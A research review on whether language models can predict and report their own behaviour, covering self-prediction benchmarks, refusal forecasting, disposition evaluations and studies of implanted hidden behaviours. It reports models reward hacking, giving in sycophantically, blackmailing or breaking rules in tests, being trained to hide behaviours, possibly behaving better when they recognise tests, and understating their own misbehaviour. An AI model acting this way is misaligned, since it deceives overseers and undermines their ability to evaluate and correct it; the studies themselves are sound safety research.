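Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for a self-advantage in newer models without fine-tuning them to predict themselves. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items across four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| K-th word | Predict a particular word near the start of its reply | 38–60% |
| Ethical dilemmas | Predict how likely it would be to choose each option after reasoning step by step | 54–70% |
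| Prompt reconstruction | Identify which of several paraphrased questions produced its reply | 36–61% |
| Heads-Up | Write clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word | 91–99% |

Only the first two tasks involve predicting an output. The third involves inferring a prompt from an output, and the fourth tests communication between copies. Heads-Up scores are so high that they leave little room for an advantage.

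Naphade and colleagues had every model make the same judgments about the others. Models were generally better at judging themselves than other models were, on average, at judging them (p = 0.021).

This does not answer the similarity objection, because the average over other models includes many dissimilar ones. In an appendix, Naphade and colleagues adjust the scores for each predictor's general ability and for how hard each model is to predict, by subtracting both averages on a logarithmic scale. The adjustment does not remove the effect of similarity between particular pairs. In the example above, if B is equally different from A and the twin, a version of the adjustment without logarithms leaves A 5.3 points better than expected on itself, 2.3 points better on its twin and 7.7 points worse on B. A would still seem to have a self-advantage, even though similarity explains all of it.

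On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's forecast of what it would decide after reasoning was closer to its eventual decision than its immediate answer was, so it did more than report its first reaction. But it may have done this by analyzing the dilemma more carefully, without using knowledge about itself. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues found that asking for a forecast made the model spread its attention more widely over the text, which they conjecture leads to a more careful analysis.

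### Forecasting a change of answer

The self-advantage tends to disappear when models predict whether something will change their answer, as in the pushback test. Binder and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B to predict whether it would switch its answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, compared with a 50% baseline. GPT-4o, given the same training on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time.

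In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) found something similar with newer models. Among other questions, they asked models whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their answer, and how likely that was. Fine-tuning improved the forecasts overall, but a Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. A self-advantage appeared in another pairing, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depended at least as much on the predictor's general ability as on whether it was predicting itself.

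One possible reason is that these forecasts require more simulation. The model would have to work out its first answer, then its response to the edited prompt or the pushback, and then compare the two. An outsider can instead learn which questions are hard and which kinds of pressure usually change the model's answer.

Stronger models also mispredict their own answers. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school maths problem correctly. With a short misleading statement added to the prompt, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. Both models said the edit would not change their answer when they were shown it and asked.

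In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code for a small programming task would call a built-in function from a given list. Only one of five samples did. It based the estimate on max() being the idiomatic and most common choice, a reasonable forecast of what programmers in general would write.

### Refusals, sensitivity and response bias

Developers have more use for forecasts about safety-relevant behaviour, such as whether a model will refuse a harmful request. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse 300 requests about topics such as weapons, drugs and fraud, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request came in three wordings. The models then received the same requests in a fresh conversation.

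Gondil analysed the forecasts with signal detection theory, a method for separating how well somebody can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they choose one of the two answers. It starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false alarm rate is the share of requests it answered after predicting that it would refuse. Two formulas combine them:

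d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, written d′, is zero if the model predicts refusal equally often whether or not it goes on to refuse. The criterion, c, measures response bias. It is negative if the model leans towards predicting refusal and positive if it leans towards predicting compliance.

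Suppose two models each refuse 100 requests and answer another 100:

| | Refusals predicted | False alarms | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 2.56 | 0 | 90% |
| Model Y | 99 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 2.58 | −1.04 | 79.5% |

A model can have low accuracy even if it is good at telling the two kinds of request apart. X and Y distinguish them equally well, but Y predicts refusal too readily. Y could be as accurate as X if it predicted refusal only when it had stronger grounds.

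Gondil found a similar contrast between real models:

| Model | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |

Llama had a higher d′ than GPT-5.2 but was less accurate, which Gondil attributes to Llama's strong bias towards predicting refusal. The bias is clear, but the reported d′ may be too high. Llama's d′ and criterion imply a false alarm rate of about 22%, but it wrongly predicted refusal for about 31% of the requests it consistently answered.

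All four models were much worse at predicting their own replies to requests that they refused in some wordings and answered in others. GPT-5.2's d′ fell from 1.78 on requests it consistently answered to 0.51 on those it usually answered. Gondil notes that variable behaviour is inherently harder to predict. If a model decides almost at random, even a perfect forecaster will often be wrong about an individual reply, a limit known as the noise ceiling.

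The scores also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil's main analysis counted partial refusals, where a model declines the request but offers something else. Counting only full refusals reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed.

High d′ values show that the models could distinguish requests they would refuse from requests they would answer. The models may not have used knowledge about themselves to do this, and Gondil did not test for it by having other models predict the same refusals. Almost any assistant will refuse a clearly harmful request and answer a clearly safe one, so knowledge of how assistants usually behave could produce most of these scores. Comparing a model's self-predictions with another model's predictions about it would be most informative on requests that some models refuse and others answer.

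### From one prompt to a tendency

Even a correct forecast that does not rely on generic knowledge covers only one prompt, and small changes in wording can greatly change behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 replies. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30. If the model had correctly predicted its error in the first case, that prediction would still not show how often it misreads code.

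Self-simulation would not supply this knowledge either, since it produces only one reply to one prompt. Models also predict their own rates of behaviour poorly when shown all the prompts at once. Blandfort and Pawar gave models the exact questions from an evaluation, and the models' predictions correlated with the measured rates at only .24 on average.

An evaluator could do the counting instead, by collecting a forecast for each prompt and adding them up, but response bias would distort the total. Model Y in the example above predicts 139 refusals in 200 requests when it refuses only 100. Model X predicts the correct total, but only because its ten misses and ten false alarms cancel out.

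## Knowing one's dispositions

To know one of its dispositions, a model has to be right about how often it does something, such as give in to users who dispute a correct answer. That rate can't be observed in a single conversation.

The rate also depends on which conversations are counted. A model might give in during 10% of disputes about history and 60% of disputes about law, so "How often do you give in?" has no definite answer until the situations are specified. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found that models' measured tendencies were reproducible but varied between settings such as making a decision, giving advice and carrying out a task. A model's score on a given trait differed by 23.4 percentage points on average between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring settings.

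Blandfort and Pawar conjecture that no single run of a model represents such a rate. They propose testing this by checking whether researchers can read a model's own rates from its activations while it answers.

### Nine evaluations

The pushback test is one of nine evaluations in Blandfort and Pawar's study. Each evaluation has several conditions, such as different MMLU subjects, and each condition has its own measured rate.

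| Evaluation | Behaviour measured | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Favouring some applicants for loans, jobs or parole over a 40-year-old white man, or the reverse | Type of decision and demographic group |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under growing pressure | Task scenarios |
| Capability | Answering MMLU questions correctly | Subjects |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer after pushback | Subjects |
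| Reward hacking | Choosing a wrong exam answer that earns more points | Subjects |
| Airline policy | Making a booking change that the airline's rules forbid | Types of customer request |
| Airline transfer | Handing the customer over to a human | Types of customer request |
| MASK | Lying when the instructions create pressure to lie | Topic and style of prompt |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking documents or letting somebody die | Combinations of scenario, goal and threat |

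Blandfort and Pawar tested six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran the last three both with and without reasoning, giving twelve entries. For each entry and evaluation, they calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. For example, a model scores well on the sycophancy evaluation if it predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives in more often.

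They compared fifteen ways of making these predictions. To avoid favoring wording that worked by chance, they chose the best version of each method using some of the conditions and did not change it afterwards. They then wrote down 13 expectations before scoring the remaining conditions, which they did only once. Nine expectations were met, one was partly met and three were not.

| Information given | Question and respondent | Mean correlation |
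|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
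| Exact test items | Other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | Nobody | +0.53 |

Models could hardly predict their own behaviour from a description alone. Seeing the exact items helped, but it helped just as much when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. The best predictor was how other models had behaved, which can be measured without self-reports.

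A model had no advantage in using its own record. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of the same record than the model did. In a separate comparison among six models, reading their own records (+0.24) helped them no more than reading another model's (+0.25).

### Whose behaviour the answers fit

The +0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems. Averaging several models' answers cancels some of their errors, so the average can be more accurate than a model's own answers even if that model knows slightly more about itself than any other single model knows about it.

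A fairer comparison scores each model's answers about itself against its own behaviour and against that of every other model. On average, the answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with the others'. This advantage of +0.02 is tiny, and answers about AI agents in general showed a similar one.

One objection is that the two versions of the question differ in more than their subject. A model could take "Would you do this?" as a request for its policy and "How many of 100 AI agents would do this?" as a request for a frequency estimate. If the scenario is addressed to "you", the model might also simulate its own response and report it as an estimate about AI agents in general.

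Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the scenarios in the third person and changed only the subject of the final question. Among the six smaller models, the correlations for "you" and for a typical AI assistant were +0.07 and +0.06 when the models saw only a description, and +0.37 and +0.38 when they saw the exact items. So neither the wording nor hidden self-simulation explains why the question about a typical AI assistant does as well as the question about "you".

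A model may predict itself better than it predicts other models without having self-knowledge. On the conditions used for choosing methods, the six models saw MMLU questions and predicted how well a named model would do on them. Their predictions scored +0.41 for themselves and +0.21 for the other models. However, their predictions about other models matched their own results (+0.28) better than those models' results (+0.21). Reading an exam question probably involves starting to solve it, so a model's own difficulty with the question affects its estimate whichever model it is predicting. On the final test conditions, the self-advantage on MMLU nearly vanished (+0.43 against +0.40).

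After Blandfort and Pawar statistically removed what other models' behaviour could predict, models' answers about the exact items still correlated at +0.12 with their own behaviour. Most of this correlation came from DiscrimEval and sycophancy. It could be a trace of self-knowledge, but the models could also have read the items carefully and noticed something that the average of other models misses.

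### How much there was to know

The correlation of +0.24 is hard to judge without knowing the highest correlation possible. Suppose a model truly gives in to 30% of disputes in some subject, and researchers measure this with 20 disputes. The measured rate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, since √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.10. Because of such errors, the highest possible correlation, called the noise ceiling, is below 1.

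If the true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points across subjects and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the real variance is 225 and the error variance is 100. About 69% of the variance in the measured rates is then real (225 / 325), and the ceiling is the square root of that share, 0.83. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the ceilings by simulating repeated measurements and checking how well they agreed. They discarded results where less than half of the variance was real. Even with the exact items, models' self-predictions typically reached only 27% of the ceiling.

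A model also can't show self-knowledge where it behaves just like every other model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the real variation is specific to one model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here, r_pool is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it accounts for. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, other models' behaviour accounts for 0.36 of the variance in the measured rates, and 0.81 of that variance is real rather than noise. Other models' behaviour therefore accounts for 0.36 / 0.81 ≈ 0.44 of the real variance, and the remaining 0.56 or so is specific to this model.

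The estimated share varies enormously between evaluations:

| Evaluation | Model-specific share | Exact items, about itself | Exact items, about AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline policy | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| DiscrimEval | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| Airline transfer | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| PropensityBench | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 |
| Reward hacking | 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| Capability | 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 |

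A null result means little when the share is small. If the ceiling for Capability is 0.9 and the share is 0.04, other models' average behaviour already reaches a correlation of about 0.88. Perfect self-knowledge could then add only 0.02, which is too little for a study of this size to detect.

DiscrimEval provides the best evidence against self-knowledge. The model predicted its own behaviour no better when the question was about itself, even though it saw everything that defines a condition and other models left three quarters of the real variation unexplained.

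In the two airline evaluations, where there was also a lot to know, the correlations were about 0.2 higher for questions about "you". But each correlation covers only seven conditions, and other models' answers about themselves did at least about as well (+0.24 and +0.21). The models also saw only the start of a long conversation, so their forecasts may be poor partly because such conversations are hard to predict.

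The share is an upper limit on what a model could know about itself, because some of the variation may come from stable quirks that no model could report. The share also depends on which other models are compared, so Blandfort and Pawar use it only to rank the evaluations.

### The flattering shift

Models give more flattering answers when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models that saw only a description put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general (confidence interval 11 to 19). When models saw the exact items, the gap was 9 points.

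On Capability, where a high rate reflects well on them, models rated themselves 7 points higher than AI agents in general, so they were not simply giving lower numbers whenever a question was about themselves. They also gave lower estimates of their own misbehaviour when the question described it more explicitly. In the reward hacking evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average estimate of its own rate fell from 75% to zero once the question explained that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points.

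Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking models about AI agents in general rather than about themselves. This reduces the average understatement from 19 points to 7 when models see only a description, but it doesn't make the individual estimates more accurate. The average size of the error, ignoring its direction, was 25 points for questions about "you" and 27 for the general question. On reward hacking, models understated their own rate by only 2 points, while their answers about AI agents were 31 points too high. Blandfort and Pawar added the analysis of this shift after seeing the test results, so it deserves less weight than the comparisons they planned.

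### Frontier models

On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of the smaller models. They scored 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which rules out a large advantage but not a moderate one. Blandfort and Pawar had expected to show that any advantage was below 0.05, but they acknowledge that the data were too imprecise.

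The comparison leaves out most of the agentic behaviour that developers worry about, because some frontier models never misbehaved. GPT-5.5 did not use a forbidden tool in any of the PropensityBench test scenarios, so its rates did not vary and there was no correlation to calculate. When asked from a description, GPT-5.5 correctly said that it would never use one. But every other model gave the same denial, and the models with measurable variation understated their rates by 42 points on average. GPT-5.5's correct denial is therefore no evidence that it knew anything specific to itself. Some frontier models may also have recognised the tests and behaved better because of it.

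### Dispositions that researchers implant

The results differ when researchers give a model an unusual disposition and then ask about it. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it to them. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained on examples of insecure code could then state, "The code I write is insecure."

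This result avoids a problem found throughout Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations. A model that relied on general knowledge of AI assistants would probably answer, wrongly, that it writes reasonably secure code.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that produces this effect. They used the three tasks from Betley and colleagues' work:

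- In the first task, models learned to prefer risky choices, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one.
- In the second, models learned to write insecure code.
- In the third, models learned to steer a conversation so that the user says a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without noticing the manipulation.

Bozoukov and colleagues trained the models with adapters, small sets of extra weights that leave the original weights unchanged. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" They also tried replacing the adapter with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's activations. The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the implanted behaviour.

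| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter across all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Smallest possible adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One trained steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and applying one task's vector to questions about the other produced the matching self-description only 10% to 22% of the time. So the models had not acquired a general ability to observe themselves. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that they may be adopting personas specific to each task.

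The results also allow a simpler explanation. A vector that makes the idea of risk more prominent could lead a model to choose risky options and to answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. Its self-report would vary with its disposition because both would have the same cause, but the model might also call everybody else a risk-taker. Asking it what a typical AI assistant prefers would help settle this, but Bozoukov and colleagues report no such control.

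### Training models to report what they have learned

Models often don't mention implanted dispositions, and researchers can train them to hide these dispositions. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a single adapter to bring them out:

1. They made several hundred fine-tuned versions of one model, usually Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behaviour. One version downplayed fire safety risks, for instance, and another added mistakes when a user asked it to fix spelling.
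2. They trained one additional adapter on many of these versions together, so that each version would describe its own behaviour when asked.
3. They trained the adapter further to prefer accurate descriptions over invented ones.
4. They added it to new models whose behaviours it had not encountered in training.

The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as subtly promoting a country's interests. Its creators had trained these models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was correct 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. When asked directly with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their hidden behaviour at least once.

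Another model had learned to exploit dozens of biases in an automated grader. The adapter raised the number of behaviours this model admitted from 2 to 16 out of 52, but the model never mentioned the overall aim of getting high scores from the grader.

The adapter could not have produced these descriptions from generic knowledge alone, because it was the same for every model while the correct descriptions differed. Each model must have contained some information about its own disposition. A very small adapter also achieved a good part of the effect, which suggests that this information was easy to access.

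It is still hard to tell whether a description is correct without already knowing the answer. Shenoy and colleagues report a high rate of false positives, in which models that lacked the trained behaviours described behaviours from the adapter's training set. They do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense, and they consider models unreliable at describing themselves without training.

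### Implanted and ordinary tendencies

Researchers usually implant a disposition by training a model on many examples of one distinctive behaviour. According to earlier work that Shenoy and colleagues cite, such narrow fine-tuning leaves clearly readable traces in the model's activations. Ordinary tendencies, such as how readily a model gives in on questions about law, arise from enormous amounts of varied training, so they may be harder for the model to report.

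Shenoy and colleagues tested part of this difference. When they implanted a behaviour after training the adapter, the model reported it in 22% of answers for one behaviour and 26% for the other. When the model already had the behaviour during adapter training, the figures fell to 8% and 10%. Both behaviours were artificial, so the decline may be larger for tendencies that nobody implanted.

The two kinds of study also test different knowledge. A model can correctly say that it writes insecure code without knowing whether it does so in 20% or 80% of cases, or for which tasks. Blandfort and Pawar's correlations depend on how well it can rank situations by how often it behaves in a certain way. Researchers could connect the two by implanting the same behaviour at several rates and checking whether the models' estimates rise accordingly.

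The implantation studies therefore show that models can have information about their dispositions that they can report. They don't show that a deployed model uses this information when a user asks what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models to teach them how often they ordinarily showed a behaviour, but this produced only narrow gains and changed the behaviour itself.

### Personality questionnaires

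In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models' scores on personality questionnaires with their behaviour. The questionnaires measured self-control and five broad traits, such as agreeableness, and the behavioural tests measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy.

About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Instructing models to be agreeable strongly raised the agreeableness they reported (a coefficient of 3.95) but hardly affected their sycophancy (0.03).

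The 52% is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems. A trait may relate to behaviour differently in a language model than in a person, so a model could describe itself accurately and still violate the human pattern. Han and colleagues also fitted the associations separately for each model, testing whether changes in its answers between runs accompanied changes in its behaviour. If a model accurately gave nearly the same description every time, this analysis would have little variation to use. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and 82% of the associations in the largest Qwen model matched the human direction.

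In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, instead of asking about human traits. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times, each in a new conversation. The answers formed five stable dimensions. Separately, the models replied to 20 everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies on the same dimensions. Three AI judges rated all 2,500 replies.

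| Dimension | Self-report and human ratings | Judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |
| Mean | .09 | .51 |

Human and AI judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports were almost unrelated to the human ratings (mean .09, confidence interval −.07 to .18).

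This comparison directly tests model-specific knowledge because it concerns which models show more of a tendency than others. If the models all relied on the same general picture of AI assistants, they would describe themselves alike, and their answers could not show which is the most cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

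Unreliable human ratings do not explain the low correlations. Given the noise in the ratings, the highest possible correlations were between .55 and .78, and guardedness had the most reliable ratings. With only 25 models, though, the results for individual dimensions are imprecise. Even the .40 correlation for verbosity could be due to chance, and models that called themselves verbose did not reliably write more words (a correlation of .12).

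Self-reports of responsiveness agreed much more closely with the AI judges (.53) than with people (.18). Contreras treats this difference as suggestive, but it is a reason not to validate self-reports with AI judges alone.

Models sometimes describe themselves as worse than they behave. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, questionnaire scores and behaviour differed by 22.7 percentage points on average. The gap was largest for acting rashly under strong emotion, where models often reported more impulsiveness than they showed. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* found the opposite for impulsiveness, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the questions and the test situations.

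### Stated preferences that predict behaviour

Some self-reports do predict behaviour well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models which entity they preferred in every pair from a set of 72, and ranked the entities from the choices. They then tested whether the ranking predicted what the models did in separate queries, where the earlier choices were not in context and so could not influence the behaviour.

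| Behaviour | Relationship with stated preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of .94 to .98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | Correlations of .80 to .91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities, with correlations of .57 to .83 |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Better for preferred entities in two models, worse in one, no clear effect in two |
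| Completing agentic tasks to benefit an entity | No detectable effect |

The correlations for advice are impressive, but "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are very similar questions. A model could answer both from the same associations, so the match may show self-consistency across related questions without showing that the model knows its dispositions. The refusal results are more interesting because the preference questions did not mention refusing. But Blandfort and Pawar point out that studies of this kind lack a baseline from other models. If most models like the same entities, one model's stated preferences might predict another's advice and refusals just as well.

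Where preferences affected accuracy on the reading questions, the effect was very small. The model with the clearest effect answered 89.5% of questions correctly for its most preferred entities and 88.9% for its least preferred. Zhou and Ackerman also found no reliable advantage for preferred outcomes in their writing competition. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user needs a task done, or that the preferences may be only shallow associations. Their agentic tests covered only ten entities per model, with five runs of each task, so they could have missed a small effect.

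## Statements that change the behaviour they describe

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, compared two lists that can read the same. A shopper uses one to choose what to put in a basket. A detective follows the shopper and writes the other, recording what goes in. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that the difference shows when the list and the basket don't match. If butter is on the list but margarine is in the basket, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

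A model's statement "I would refuse" may record a tendency that the model has anyway, or it may help to produce the refusal. An evaluator who only checks that the model refused can't tell which, because the statement matches the behaviour in both cases. To find out, the evaluator has to change either the statement or the behaviour and see whether the other changes too.

### The two-way test

An evaluator can test whether a model's statements about itself follow its behaviour by changing the behaviour first. Suppose developers fine-tune the model on examples of it answering requests it used to refuse, without training it on any questions about itself. If it now says "I would answer" in a new conversation, its statement has followed the change in behaviour.

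The evaluator can also replace "I would refuse" with "I would answer" in the model's own turn before making the request, or remove the statement by making the request in a separate session. If the model then refuses less often, the statement was influencing its behaviour.

| Why statement and behaviour match | Does the statement follow a changed behaviour? | Does the behaviour follow a changed statement? |
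|---|---|---|
| The model tracks its own disposition | Yes | No |
| In-context influence | No | Yes |
| Generic knowledge, or a constant answer about a common behaviour | No | No |
| One underlying cause produces both | Only if the change affects that cause | No |

These explanations can both be true. A model might track its disposition and also be influenced by what it has just said, in which case both answers would be "yes".

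Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on another model's replies, which changed its behaviour, and its forecasts of that behaviour partly shifted to match. Armstrong changed the statement by inserting a "Yes" or "No" into the conversation, and the models' next answers shifted. Neither experiment tested both how behaviour affects statements and how statements affect behaviour for the same behaviour.

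Both interventions can also change more than the evaluator intends. Fine-tuning alters the weights that produce the model's statement as well as those that produce its behaviour, so a new statement may be unrelated to the new behaviour. The evaluator can check for this by also asking the model what a typical AI assistant would do. If that answer changes just as much, the training has probably changed the model's representation of assistants in general.

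Testing the behaviour in a separate session removes both the evaluator's question and the model's answer from the context. Merely asking people about a behaviour can change it, which survey researchers call the mere-measurement effect. According to Blandfort and Pawar, one assumption behind self-prediction experiments is that asking has no such effect.

### One session or two

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, measured what happens when the statement is no longer in the context. They gave 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, a questionnaire and four behavioural tasks:

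- In a card game, the model chose how many cards to turn over, each of which could bring a reward or a penalty.
- In the sycophancy task, it answered a moral dilemma, saw somebody else's conflicting opinion and answered again.
- In the honesty task, it answered factual questions, said how confident it was, then stated its confidence again on review.
- In the implicit bias task, it took a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures stereotyped associations.

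The questionnaire followed the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that people's attitudes, the social pressure they perceive and their sense of control shape their intentions, which then shape what they do. Its items concern one specific behaviour, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about .47, while the correlation for broad personality traits rarely exceeds .20.

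Each questionnaire came in two versions that described different policies, such as relying on one's own judgment or deferring when uncertain. Kocielnik and colleagues combined these with 27 settings of temperature, random seed and instructions, which gave about 54 observations per model and task. They calculated whether a stronger stated intention or attitude went with more of the matching behaviour. The task followed the questionnaire either in the same conversation or in a new one with the same settings. The researchers did not tell the models to be consistent.

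| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Stability of self-report | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

The first two columns of numbers show how strongly self-reports correlated with behaviour. The stability columns show how strongly results from one kind of session correlated with those from the other.

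For sycophancy, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour disappeared when the two were measured in separate sessions. The self-reports were fairly stable (+0.59), but the behaviour changed. How readily a model gave way after the questionnaire did not predict how readily it gave way without it. If the self-reports had described a lasting disposition, they should have matched the behaviour in both kinds of session. Random variation in the behaviour can't explain the result either, because noise would not have correlated with the self-reports at +0.47 in the shared session. The questionnaire most likely produced the behaviour that then seemed to confirm the self-reports.

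In some models, the pattern of behaviour even reversed. For Qwen 235B, sycophancy in the two kinds of session correlated at −0.96.

Most of the match for honesty remained, so in-context influence cannot account for all of it. This is the best candidate for self-knowledge among the four tasks, though Kocielnik and colleagues call it provisional. They could not use one of their checks for models that simply agree with everything, because the two honesty policies, well-calibrated confidence and stable confidence, are not opposites. They also did not have another model answer the questionnaire on the first model's behalf.

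In tests of implicit bias, models gave more stereotyped responses when they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. The relationship was stable enough for an evaluator to predict bias from these statements, but only by treating a stronger stated intention as a sign of more bias.

Across all tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation in separate sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5's correlation fell slightly, from +0.75 in the shared session to +0.65 in separate ones, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from +0.38 to +0.66. Qwen 235B looked almost as coherent as Claude in the shared session (+0.72), but its correlation fell to −0.14 in separate sessions.

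Giving the models 30 different character descriptions to play made their self-reports more stable in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but it did not restore the match between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it. A company that gives its assistant a persona could therefore get a distinctive and consistent self-description without distinctive behaviour.

The near-zero correlation for sycophancy concerns only differences between observations of the same model. A model that correctly gave the same rate every time would show no differences in its reports, so the correlation doesn't prove that models are wrong about how sycophantic they usually are.

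The experiment also can't separate the effect of the model's answers from the effect of the questions. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it. Evaluators could separate the two effects by keeping the questions in the context and replacing the model's answers with opposite ones, much as Armstrong did with single words.

The distinction matters less in practice, because users usually don't give a deployed model a questionnaire first. An audit that asks a model about sycophancy and then tests for it in the same conversation could make the model seem less sycophantic than it will be with users. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend separate sessions for safety tests meant to predict behaviour in deployment.

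### Promises under pressure

A statement that stays in the context does not guarantee the behaviour either. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models compliance decisions from 12 regulated domains. Each run had three steps:

1. They asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
2. They presented a scenario with several options, some of which broke the rules. In most scenarios the model was also under pressure, for example from a deadline or a manager.
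3. They challenged the model's decision and recorded its final choice.

Another model rated the strength of the initial commitment from 1 to 5 and gave a 4 or 5 in all 5,760 runs. In the standard condition, GLM-5.3-Flash then broke the rules in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and Gemma 4 31B in 2.9%.

Every model always promised to comply, so the promises could not help predict which model would break the rules or when. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their "say-do gap" is in effect the rate of rule-breaking. They suggest that asking about the specific scenario might have produced more informative commitments.

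It is also unclear whether promising made any difference. Every run began with the question about commitment, so no comparison group faced the same pressure without a promise. The models might have complied in 94% to 97% of runs anyway.

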